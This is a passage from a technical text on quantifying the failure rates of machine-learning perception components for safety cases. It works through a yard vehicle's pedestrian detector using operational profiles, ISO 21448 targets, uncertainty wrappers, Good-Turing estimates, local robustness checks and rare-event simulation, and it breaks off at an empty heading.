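Similarly, low sun in the yard may matter mainly at one gate. If 6 of the 200 low-sun encounters took place there, and the detector missed all six people but nobody elsewhere, the 3% low-sun miss rate is an average of 100% at the gate and 0% in the rest of the yard. If a new shift plan sends half of the low-sun traffic through the gate, the low-sun miss rate will rise to about 50%, although the operational profile still lists "low sun, 5%".

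Dividing conditions more finely helps until the data run out. Ten factors with three values each give 59,049 combinations, nearly twenty times the number of test encounters. (The next section takes this division further, to small cells of the input space.)

An untested condition is hard to notice because the frequencies of the others still add up to 100%. If 2% of encounters occur in fog, where the detector misses 20% of people, the true summer rate is 0.98 × 0.345% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.74%, more than twice the calculated 0.345%. The team should add a row for untested conditions and, as with any unknown rate, enter a failure probability of 1 until it has data. In this example, that would raise the calculated summer rate to 2.3%.

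### Targets under ISO 21448

ISO 21448 makes triggering conditions, such as low sun, part of the safety argument for road vehicles. Developers first set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of injuries, and then a validation target, a value used as evidence that the vehicle meets the criterion. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) examines how the standard defines and combines these quantities.

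The term "occurrence" is easy to confuse because ISO 21448 and FMEA use it differently. In ISO 21448, it is the probability of encountering a triggering condition, so low sun has an occurrence of 5% in the summer profile. An FMEA occurrence rating for misses in low sun also depends on how often the detector fails in those conditions. "Exposure" is a separate quantity that refers to being in a scenario where the hazard can lead to harm.

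Putze and colleagues found that the standard's requirements allow developers to evaluate every risk qualitatively. For developers who want numbers, an annex gives an example:

A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

A_H is the acceptable rate of harm, and R_HB is the corresponding acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour. The other factors are the probabilities that the behaviour occurs where it can cause harm, that nobody prevents the accident, and that the injury reaches the stated severity.

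Suppose the yard may have one serious injury per million operating hours, and the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the vehicle may fail to brake for a person at most 10⁻⁴ times per hour. The annex then calculates how long a test without any such failure has to last:

τ = −ln(1 − 0.95) ÷ 10⁻⁴ ≈ 30,000 hours

The detector's summer rate of 0.0069 misses per hour is 69 times the permitted rate.

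Putze and colleagues have three objections to the annex. It leaves out some of the circumstances on which each probability depends, it covers only one hazardous behaviour and scenario when several can cause the same harm, and it takes the probabilities from field data as if they did not depend on the vehicle. A vehicle that prefers motorways, for example, will meet more trucks. They propose a sum over all known combinations of triggering condition T, hazardous behaviour B and hazardous event E that lead to harm H:

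P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

The first two factors correspond to f_c and p_c, and the right-hand side is an upper limit because combinations can overlap. The added conditions can change the result considerably. For example, low sun may also dazzle the pedestrian. Suppose 10% of missed people fail to get out of the way by day and at night, but 30% fail to in low sun. Then 0.0645% of summer encounters end in a collision, whereas using 10% throughout would give 0.0345%.

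The inequality is better suited than the annex to weighting error rates by operating conditions, but Putze and colleagues do not say how to obtain all the probabilities. They also assume that harm arises only through combinations that somebody has identified.

A team can reverse the calculation to set a target for each condition. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) suggests limiting the probability of hazardous behaviour within a set of scenarios whose exposure is known. If the team allows low sun to add at most 0.05 percentage points to the yard's miss rate, the detector can miss up to 1% of people in low sun under the summer profile but only 0.25% under the winter one.

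### Uncertainty wrappers

Choosing conditions by hand takes judgement, and the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) has worked on a way to find them from data. Its white paper *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) distinguishes errors that remain under good conditions, extra errors from poor input quality, and errors from using a model outside the setting its developers validated it for.

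An uncertainty wrapper is a component around the model that estimates how likely the current output is to be wrong. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), the wrapper first checks whether the model is within its intended setting, for example by comparing the vehicle's GPS position with permitted boundaries. It then uses a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of tests on measurable conditions. In the yard, the tree might test whether the sun is below 10 degrees and then whether the camera faces it. An algorithm chooses tests that separate inputs with high error rates from those with low ones. The error estimate for each final group, or leaf, comes from labelled data.

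*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applied the method to a model that classifies cells, including lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The researchers calibrated the leaves on separate data at 99% confidence. They removed leaves with fewer than 200 cases from the lymphocyte wrappers and leaves with fewer than 50 from the others. Even with no errors, a leaf with 200 cases has a 99% upper limit of 2.3% on its error rate by the exact binomial formula, and a leaf with 50 cases has a limit of 8.8%.

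At the same confidence level, the yard detector's upper limits would be about 0.4% by day, 1.4% at night and 7.1% in low sun. The vehicle could use these limits while driving, for example by slowing down whenever the limit exceeds 2%. But because the boundary between conditions is sharp, the limit jumps as soon as the sun drops below 10 degrees, even though the image has hardly changed.

Before using a wrapper's figures in a worksheet, an analyst also has to check what they measure. Some versions tested in the medical study had separate trees for different model outputs. In the yard, the tree for "nobody" outputs would estimate how often those outputs are wrong. If 10% of low-sun clips contain a person and the detector misses the person in 3% of those clips, about 0.33% of its "nobody" outputs are wrong. That is about a ninth of the miss rate in the worksheet row.

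### Conditions that nobody has listed

Developers cannot weight a triggering condition they do not know about. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate known scenarios explicitly and to show through statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

One way to find new conditions is to search existing recordings. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) used statistical tests to flag scenes in which a laser-based system behaved unexpectedly, and experts then looked for explanations. They found possible new triggering conditions, such as cars loaded on a trailer, in 33 of the 62 scenes flagged for missed objects. Another explanation was wrong reference labels, which are a fault in the test rather than a condition on the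 road. The experts could not explain the other 29 scenes, but the paper does not conclude that no explanation exists.

The Good–Turing estimator goes further and estimates how often something new will turn up:

probability that the next case belongs to an unseen category ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here n is the number of cases and f₁ is the number of categories that appeared exactly once. Removing a random case from the sample eliminates its category only if that category appeared once, which has probability f₁/n. The next case from the same source should belong to a new category with about the same probability.

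Suppose the yard team describes each of its 3,000 encounters by light, weather, clothing, posture and place, and 60 combinations appear only once. The estimated probability that the next encounter has a combination not yet seen is 60/3,000, or 2%. These unseen combinations would raise the miss rate by up to 2 percentage points if the detector missed everyone in them, but would barely change it if the detector did as well in them as elsewhere.

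A variant in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) counts only the categories of interest, which in the yard are the causes of misses. If six of the 12 misses result from low sun, two from dark hoods at night and four from causes that each appeared once, an estimated 4/3,000, or about 0.13%, of future encounters would end in a miss from a cause the team has not seen yet. This is a third of the total miss rate.

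The estimate assumes independent cases from an unchanging source. Under that assumption, *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n, so the typical error for 3,000 cases is at most about 1.4 percentage points. If the encounters come from 100 recordings and each recording counts as only one independent case, the limit is 7.9 points. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) presents an estimator with far less bias than Good–Turing, but it would make little difference in the yard because the Good–Turing bias is at most 1/n, or 0.03 percentage points here.

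The choice of categories matters more. If an engineer files the four single causes under "unusual posture", f₁ becomes zero, and so does the estimate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how strongly this choice affects the share of use that falls into categories with too few examples. In a dataset of movements recorded by wearable sensors, also distinguishing sensor tilt and intensity turned 14 activities into 78 categories. With still finer categories, about 95% of cases belonged to categories with fewer than five examples. The figure was similar for 275 hospital admissions.

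Pal and colleagues present their measure as an application of Good–Turing, but they calculated these results from the observed frequencies, which give every unseen category a probability of zero. The 95% therefore measures how thinly their own samples cover the chosen categories. It is also not an error rate, because a model may work well on a category with few examples.

None of these estimates can account for a factor that nobody recorded. If the team's descriptions have no entry for pictures on trailers, the first trailer with a life-size picture of a person will look like an ordinary trailer in the data. The yard's worksheet can use the 0.13% for misses from causes not yet seen, as long as the row also lists the categories used to calculate it and the team recounts them whenever a miss fits none of them.

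## Combining local robustness checks with an operational profile

The number of recorded encounters limits how finely the yard's operating conditions can be divided, but a computer can produce many more test inputs by slightly altering recorded images. Testing the detector on these inputs shows its local robustness, which is how consistently it gives the correct output in a small region around an input. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) combine such local results with an operational profile to estimate one failure probability for a whole classifier in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*.

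Zhao and colleagues use the term "probability of misclassification per input" (pmi) for the chance that the model gives the wrong class for the next input in use. It is a probability of failure per demand, with each input counted as a demand. They add local checks because a classifier can get a test image right and a nearly identical image wrong, as happened with the liver scans discussed earlier.

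### One sum over many cells

The method divides the input space, which is the set of all possible inputs, into m small cells. Op_i is the probability that the next input in use falls into cell i, and λ_i is the share of inputs in that cell that the model misclassifies. Then

pmi = Σ (from i = 1 to m) Op_i × λ_i

This is the weighted sum from the previous section with cells in place of daylight, darkness and low sun. In an invented example, three cells cover the whole input space:

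| Cell | Probability in use (Op_i) | Share misclassified (λ_i) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0020 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.0023 |

The model gets 0.23% of inputs wrong, and most of these errors come from cell C, although only a tenth of inputs fall there.

λ_i has to count errors against the true label. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to everything. It is perfectly consistent and useless.

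Like accuracy, the pmi combines all kinds of error. For a worksheet row about missed people, the analyst should add up the contributions to the pmi from only the cells that show a person, then divide by those cells' combined probability. If only cells B and C show people, the miss rate is 0.0023 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.58%.

### Estimating the parts

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on a challenge from the rail-technology company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and its class could stand for a red or a green traffic light. The calculation has five steps:

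1. Choose the cell size. The smallest distance between two recorded points with different labels was 0.004013, so Zhao and colleagues made the cells 0.004 wide. This gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Give each cell a true label. A cell that contains recorded points takes their label. In an empty cell, the model classifies random points, and its most frequent answer becomes the label.
3. Estimate λ_i. The computer draws random points evenly from the cell and counts how many the model misclassifies.
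4. Estimate Op_i. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump over every recorded point and adds the bumps together. The height of the sum at the cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the probability.
5. Add the products and calculate an upper limit.

In the first step, Zhao and colleagues assume that all inputs in a small enough cell have the same true label. If later data in a cell have two different labels, they set its λ_i to 1. The cells are narrower than the smallest gap in the original data, so this cautious rule can apply only after new data arrive.

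For the upper limit, the analyst needs the variance of every estimate. The variance of λ_i follows from the number of random points. For Op_i, the computer repeatedly draws new datasets from the recorded points and measures how much the density changes. The variances combine as

Var(pmi) = Σ [λ_i² × Var(Op_i) + Op_i² × Var(λ_i) + Var(Op_i) × Var(λ_i)]

upper limit = pmi + 1.96 × √Var(pmi), for 97.5% confidence

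Suppose we test 10,000 points in each of the three cells above, and every Op_i has a standard error of 0.01. The variance of the pmi is then about 6.9 × 10⁻⁸ and its standard error 0.00026, so the upper limit is about 0.28%. Cell A adds nothing to the variance because none of its points failed. By the rule of three, its true λ could still be as high as 0.03%, which would add 0.018 percentage points to the pmi.

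The variance formula also treats all the estimates as independent. Zhao and colleagues concede that this is hard to justify in practice but consider the model useful as a first approximation. In the Siemens example, the bumps have a width setting of 0.2, which is 50 cells, so the density estimates of neighbouring cells tend to be wrong in the same direction. If 62,500 equal errors were all in the same direction, the standard error of their sum would be √62,500 = 250 times larger than the formula gives.

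### Lower than the test error

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the Siemens points, to two other sets of artificial points, and to the image benchmarks MNIST and CIFAR-10. The third column gives the average λ_i when every cell counts equally.

| Dataset | Test-set error | Equal-weight average | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
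| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

For the Siemens points, the pmi is higher than the equal-weight average because the model makes most of its errors near the border between the classes, where points are common. The published 97.5% upper limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. This limit is consistent with the published variance column only if the column contains standard errors. If it contains variances, as its heading indicates, the formula gives a limit of 0.88%.

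A bigger problem is that the estimated pmi is lower than the test-set error, by a factor of 3.7 for the Siemens points and almost 10 for the sparse points. Zhao and colleagues assume that the recorded data follow the operational profile. If the test points do too, the test-set error is already a fair estimate of the pmi, and the two should differ only by chance.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models' robustness on such simple data. The rule for empty cells is a more likely cause. If the model misclassifies every point in an empty cell, its wrong answer becomes the cell's "true" label and λ_i is zero. This would also explain why the gap is largest for the sparse points and shrinks to a factor of 1.5 for the dense ones.

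The same could happen in the yard if the team has no labelled images of people at the gate in low sun and the detector reports nobody there. The method would then record those cells as empty scenes that the detector classified correctly.

To exclude such cases, Zhao and colleagues assume that the model does better than random guessing in every cell. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption when a model performs very poorly in some regions. They suggest paying people to label those regions, but the team would first have to find them.

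### From points to images

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2^196,608 possible images, which is too many to test a separate cell for each.

Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed the images with a variational autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a few numbers and can rebuild an approximate image from them. They used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, estimated the density in this compressed space, and tested only the most probable cells (170,000 and 23,000, respectively). For the untested cells, they suggest either an average value or a λ_i of 1. Using 1 is safe, but if the tested cells cover 99% of use, the remaining 1% adds one percentage point to the pmi, two and a half times the yard detector's miss rate.

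Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, replaced the ranking with random sampling. They compress each recorded image, estimate its density, and rebuild a clean version of it. Around this version they define a ball, which contains every image in which no pixel differs from the centre by more than a radius ε. They then draw k balls at random, estimate λ_i in each with multilevel splitting (a technique for rare failures, covered in the next section), and calculate

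pmi ≈ Σ w_i × λ_i ÷ Σ w_i

where the weight w_i is the estimated density at the ball's centre. The upper limit reflects only the variation among the k balls, because Dong and colleagues assume that errors in the density and in each λ_i are negligible by comparison.

The weights appear to count the operational profile twice. If the recorded images follow the profile, as the model assumes, common scenes already supply more balls than rare ones. In the three-cell example, with cells of equal size, images would come from the cells in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Weighting by density again turns these into 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46:

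pmi = (0.36 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.02) ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.00063

That is just over a quarter of the correct value, 0.0023. A plain average over the balls would avoid the problem. Dong and colleagues report this average for comparison, and for their normally trained image models it was higher than the test-set error.

They also assessed models after adversarial training, which replaces the training images with versions altered to mislead the model.

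| Model | Test-set error | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test-set error but cut the pmi by more than two thirds. Robustness training often reduces accuracy on undisturbed images, and *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) describes the loss as significant for all the robustness methods it cites. Developers would keep the normally trained model if they chose by test-set error but replace it if they chose by pmi. Choosing by pmi is right only if the images the model receives in use contain disturbances like those in the balls.

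The MNIST estimate of 0.047% is hard to accept. It is 50 times lower than the test-set error and 77 times lower than the 3.65% in the 2021 paper, where the test-set error was the same. The two papers used different radii and chose their cells differently, and the double weighting may have lowered the later figure. Dong and colleagues also evaluated 70,000 balls, which is the number of images in the complete MNIST dataset, and 60,000 of those are training images. If they drew the balls from that dataset, most were centred on versions of images the model had trained on.

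Two further case studies used robots. In a simulated water tank, an underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and its docking cage. Adversarial training lowered its detector's mean average precision from 0.917 to 0.854 but improved the pmi. For a real ground robot that recognised five traffic signs, precision fell from 0.988 to 0.801. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss of accuracy can make a model less reliable overall.

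They also tested CORONET, a tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. It uses only 11 inputs, so they could compare their estimate with one from 100,000 plain random samples, and the two agreed. The agreement supports the sampling calculation, but it doesn't show that the sampled disturbances resemble real differences between patients.

### The estimate in a safety argument

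Dong and colleagues also show how to use the pmi in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. For the underwater vehicle, the argument starts with a hazard study. Specialists apply guide words such as "too late" and "wrong value" to each flow of data and record the possible consequences. A wrong value from the object detector, for example, could bring the vehicle too close to a pipeline. A fault tree then connects this hazard to the misclassification that causes it and determines how often the misclassification may occur.

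The argument includes the pmi as a claim, held with a stated confidence, that the misclassification probability is below this limit. Supporting claims cover the cell size, the profile, the local tests and the final sum. Each assumption becomes a separate claim that somebody has to justify for the application. This makes the method more useful to a reviewer than its numbers alone would suggest, because the reviewer can ask for evidence that every cell has one true label, or that the data follow the profile.

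The example has no numerical safety target. Dong and colleagues wanted to compare the vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but expected a lack of data on how often people fail at the task and urged the industry to collect it.

The argument also covers only classification and leaves claims about an object's position, detection timing and tracking undeveloped. Dong and colleagues count only the first image in which each object appears, so that they can treat inputs as independent, but the yard vehicle's failure definition is five consecutive missed frames. A detector that finds a person immediately and then loses them for a second would pass their test but fail under the yard's definition.

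### Pixel noise and real variation

The assumption that each cell has one true label comes from research on image benchmarks. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured how far apart images of different classes are in four datasets. Except for a handful of very noisy examples, the distance was 3 to 7 times the size of the disturbances that researchers usually apply. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found less separation. Five contained examples with very similar features but different labels, and only 68% of the examples in one of these five and 79% in another satisfied the assumption.

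Zhao and colleagues believe a suitable cell size exists for any real classification problem but accept that it is hard to estimate. They propose remeasuring the gap as labelled data accumulate and redrawing the cells when it changes. In the yard, the gap may be extremely small. Two images of a dark space between trailers, one with a person and one without, can differ by less than the camera's noise. A person at the edge of the vehicle's path can also move into it without changing any pixel much.

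A ball defined by pixel distance also excludes most of the changes that matter. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the underwater vehicle's radius of 0.06 lets each pixel change by up to 6% of the full range. Low sun or a step to the side can change large parts of an image by far more, which puts the image outside the ball even though the correct answer is still "person".

Sampling uniformly inside the ball changes every pixel independently, like television static, whereas rain, blur and glare change neighbouring pixels together. For one CIFAR-10 image, Dong and colleagues report a λ of 1.92 × 10⁻²² after adversarial training. Such noise will practically never change the model's answer for that image, but the result doesn't show how the model would classify the same object from another angle.

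They reply that inputs within a small cell probably differ only by noise, so an even distribution is reasonable. They accept that this needs to be justified in each safety case, and that for real data the distribution should ideally follow natural variation such as changes in lighting.

Even with realistic disturbances, altered copies are not new encounters. Suppose the yard team makes 1,000 copies of each of its 3,000 encounters with fresh camera noise. Where the detector originally found the person (2,988 encounters), it misses 0.05% of the copies. In the other 12, it misses 90%. The average is

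(2,988 × 0.0005 + 12 × 0.9) ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.41%

These 3 million results still count as only 3,000 encounters in any confidence limit, but they show which of the 2,988 successes were close to being failures.

Computing time also limits the method. On a machine with a data-centre graphics processor, each CIFAR-10 ball took 6.74 seconds, so 25,000 balls would take about 47 hours if tested one after another. The yard's 90,000 test frames would take a week at the same speed, and camera images are much larger than CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels. The team would also have to repeat the tests after each retraining. Zhao and colleagues answer that many computers can share the work and that human labelling is the greater burden. Their method reduces labelling because altered copies inherit the original's label.

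### Later versions of the model

The 2021 papers sum up their approach as reliability = generalisability × robustness. They offer this as a concept rather than a formula, but an analyst could easily take it literally. Suppose the yard detector finds 99.6% of people in the test and gives the same answer for 99.9% of noisy copies. Multiplying these gives 99.5%, or a miss rate of 0.5%. But the test recordings contained camera noise, so the original 0.4% miss rate already includes the misses that such noise causes.

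Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns against this double counting. If representative sampling already covers the variation around an input, a local check only shows part of the existing estimate. He also writes that a small pixel distance alone doesn't prove that two inputs require the same answer. He wants a model of how each demand varies in use, with evidence for how often each variation occurs, instead of an even distribution within a cell.

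That evidence will often be missing. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) therefore treats the distribution of disturbances as unknown and aims for a conservative estimate. Zhao suggests applying the idea to a justified set of possible distributions and using the worst result. If the yard detector misses a particular person in 0.1% of copies with static, 0.4% with blur and 2% with glare, and nobody knows how common each disturbance is, the team would enter 2%.

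In other follow-up work, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies operational profiles to language models and returns to broad categories instead of tiny cells. Zhao reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of the two tasks.

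*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) also allows for uncertainty about the profile itself when it assesses systems of several language models. It divides demands into groups of similar difficulty and uses a method called the imprecise Dirichlet model. If m of M logged demands fall into a group, the model places that group's probability between

m ÷ (M + s) and (m + s) ÷ (M + s)

where the analyst chooses s, often 1 or 2. Suppose a new yard has logged only 40 encounters, 2 of them in low sun. With s = 2, low sun accounts for between 4.8% and 9.5% of encounters. A condition that never appeared in the log gets a range from zero to 4.8%, which is a more honest treatment of missing data than letting the detector choose its own labels.

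Zhao acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the combined framework as a whole, and he proposes judging competing models by how well they predict failures in later use. The yard team could try this with its existing recordings by predicting the August and September misses from the earlier months, once from the plain miss rate and once with local checks added. But the entire test had only 12 misses, so the local checks would have to improve the predictions a lot before the team could distinguish the difference from chance.

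## Estimating rare failure probabilities by simulation

The yard team can measure a miss rate of 0.4% by counting, but it also wants to know how often the vehicle hits somebody. A collision requires the detector to miss a person who then stays in the path until the vehicle is too close to stop. Suppose a collision happens in one encounter in a million (another invented figure). No yard has enough encounters to measure such a rate, so engineers use simulation. Each run starts from a scenario, which is a set of numbers such as the person's walking speed and the height of the sun. The computer draws these numbers from a scenario distribution, meant to match the operational profile, and then simulates the encounter.

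### Why plain sampling fails

In plain Monte Carlo sampling, the computer draws N scenarios at random and counts the failures. If the failure probability is p, the relative standard error of the estimate is

relative error = √[(1 − p) ÷ (N × p)]

Estimating a failure probability p of one in a million with a relative error of 10% requires a number of runs N of about 1 ÷ (10⁻⁶ × 0.1²), or 100 million. The relative error depends almost entirely on the number of failures in the sample, and an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. In one experiment in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020), a single run took up to a minute. At one minute per run, 100 million runs would take one computer about 190 years.

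Plain sampling needs only about 25,000 runs to estimate the 0.4% miss rate. Rare-event simulation methods estimate very small probabilities with far fewer runs, but they add overhead. Sinha and colleagues found that, on a simple test problem, these methods beat plain sampling only for probabilities below about one in a thousand.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability density of scenario x in use and q(x) its density under the proposal. F(x) is 1 if the scenario ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

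P(failure) = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx = ∫ F(x) × [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × q(x) dx

The last expression is an average over draws from q, so the estimate is

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × Σ F(xᵢ) × w(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x)

These are the same importance weights that converted the summer test to a winter profile. Here the team chooses q to produce many failures with small weights.

Suppose the brightness of a yard scene, Z, follows a standard normal distribution, and the vehicle fails whenever glare pushes Z above 4.75. The probability of this is 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. If the computer draws Z from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 instead of 0, half of the draws are failures. Each one has the weight

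w(z) = φ(z) ÷ φ(z − 4.75) = e^(−4.75z + 4.75²/2)

where φ is the standard normal density. A draw at 4.75 adds 0.0000126 to the sum, and a draw at 5.75 adds about 116 times less. The relative variance of a single draw is

e^(4.75²) × P(Z > 9.5) ÷ P(Z > 4.75)² − 1 ≈ 5.4

A relative error of 10% therefore takes 5.4 ÷ 0.1², or about 540 draws, instead of nearly 100 million.

In this example the location of the failures was known. The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their probability in use. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But constructing this proposal requires already knowing the failure probability. The cross-entropy method approximates it in steps. The computer draws scenarios, selects the most dangerous 1%, say, and shifts the proposal towards them, allowing for their weights, then repeats the process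 with the new proposal.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, one form of which is also called subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It needs a score that shows how close a run came to failure. For the yard vehicle, the score could be the smallest gap between the vehicle and the person:

1. Run 1,000 random scenarios and keep the 100 with the smallest gaps. Suppose the largest gap among these is 3 metres, which becomes the first level.
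2. Copy the 100 scenarios until there are 1,000 again.
3. Change each copy slightly many times, for example by varying the walking speed. Reject every change that takes the gap back above 3 metres, and accept the others by a rule that keeps common scenarios more frequent than unlikely ones.
4. Keep the 100 copies with the smallest gaps and repeat until the gap reaches zero.

If reaching failure takes six levels, each with a probability of 0.1, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 independent runs at each level, each level's estimate has a relative variance of 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The six variances add up to 0.054, so the relative error is √0.054, or about 23%. Plain sampling with 6,000 runs would have less than a 1% chance of producing even one failure.

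This is the ideal case. In practice, copies of the same scenario stay similar unless the computer changes them many times, and each change takes another run. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) used 10,000 copies and 1,000 changes per copy at each level. At those settings, six levels take about 60 million evaluations of the network. Plain sampling would need about 185 million for the same ideal accuracy, or roughly three times as many. For a probability of one in a billion, it would need more than a thousand times as many.

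### Results for networks and simulated vehicles

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had defined 500 properties that the network should satisfy, and proofs had shown that it could violate 172 of them. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling missed the 8 rarest even with 10 billion draws per property. Where violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure, the two methods' estimates agreed closely. They also agreed for an image classifier with about 2 million weights, but that test used single images with pixel noise, which has the limits described in the previous section.

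If a violation is impossible, splitting would never finish, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate reaches a chosen minimum probability and report zero. An analyst who gets this zero should enter the minimum probability instead.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used the cross-entropy method to test complete driving systems on a simulated stretch of the I-80 motorway in California. Models learned from recorded traffic controlled the five surrounding cars. An event counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a set limit. Under the sampling distribution learned by the cross-entropy method, the surrounding cars boxed in the test car and those behind it drove about 20% faster. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

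The gain in accuracy is less clear once the training runs are counted. For a driving system that relied mainly on a laser scanner, 100,000 runs from the learned proposal gave a probability of 19.8 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 45%. Learning the proposal had taken up to 500,000 runs, and plain sampling with all 600,000 would have had a relative error of about 37%. For a camera-based system, learning took only 20,000 runs, and the two methods were about equally accurate for the rarest event. Learning a proposal may still be worthwhile if the team also wants a collection of realistic dangerous scenarios.

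Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulator runs, which makes their comparison fairer. Their method, neural bridge sampling, replaces the sharp levels of splitting with a gradual shift towards dangerous scenarios. It also uses gradients to find changes that make a scenario more dangerous. The errors below are square roots of the published mean-square errors over ten trials. For the two racing systems, the errors include only random variation.

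| Simulated system | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing system A | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing system B | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

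Splitting did worse than plain sampling for the hill-climbing car, because the failures lie in a thin, irregular region where slightly changed copies easily get stuck. The car's controller was mathematically proven to work from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest, but a tiny random starting speed was enough to cause the failures. The two racing systems, which drive from images, have almost the same average score (903 and 899), yet one fails more than twice as often as the other, a difference that comparing averages would miss.

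*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest reduction in the amount of simulation needed. Feng and colleagues trained the simulated cars around a test vehicle to make dangerous moves at selected moments. Each driving episode is weighted by the product, over all time steps, of each move's probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test. This product would vary enormously if the test changed the probabilities at every step. Feng and colleagues change them only at critical moments, so nearly all the factors equal 1.

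On a simulated two-lane motorway, their method estimated the crash rate to within 30% after an average of 91,000 tests, compared with 190 million in ordinary simulated traffic. They also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests. But the scenarios varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, not the weather or light, so these crash rates do not account for failures such as a camera missing a person in low sun.

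### Finding failures and estimating their probability

Many simulation tools only search for failures, a task engineers call falsification. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two such methods to a commercial self-driving truck system. The methods found failures where plain sampling had found none, and a statistical analysis then identified patterns of sensor noise common to the failures. Such a result can add causes to an FMEA worksheet, but it doesn't provide their occurrence ratings.

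The number of failures a search finds depends on how intensively it targets them. In the accelerated motorway tests by Feng and colleagues, the test vehicle crashed in 0.32% of episodes. Its crash rate in ordinary simulated traffic was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per episode, about 20,000 times lower. Converting the first rate into the second requires the weights, so if a tool reports 32 crashes in 10,000 runs without them, an analyst can't calculate the rate in ordinary traffic.

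A search that finds no failures doesn't provide a failure rate either, because the rule of three applies to random draws from the operational profile, and a search program doesn't draw its scenarios that way.

### Confident underestimates

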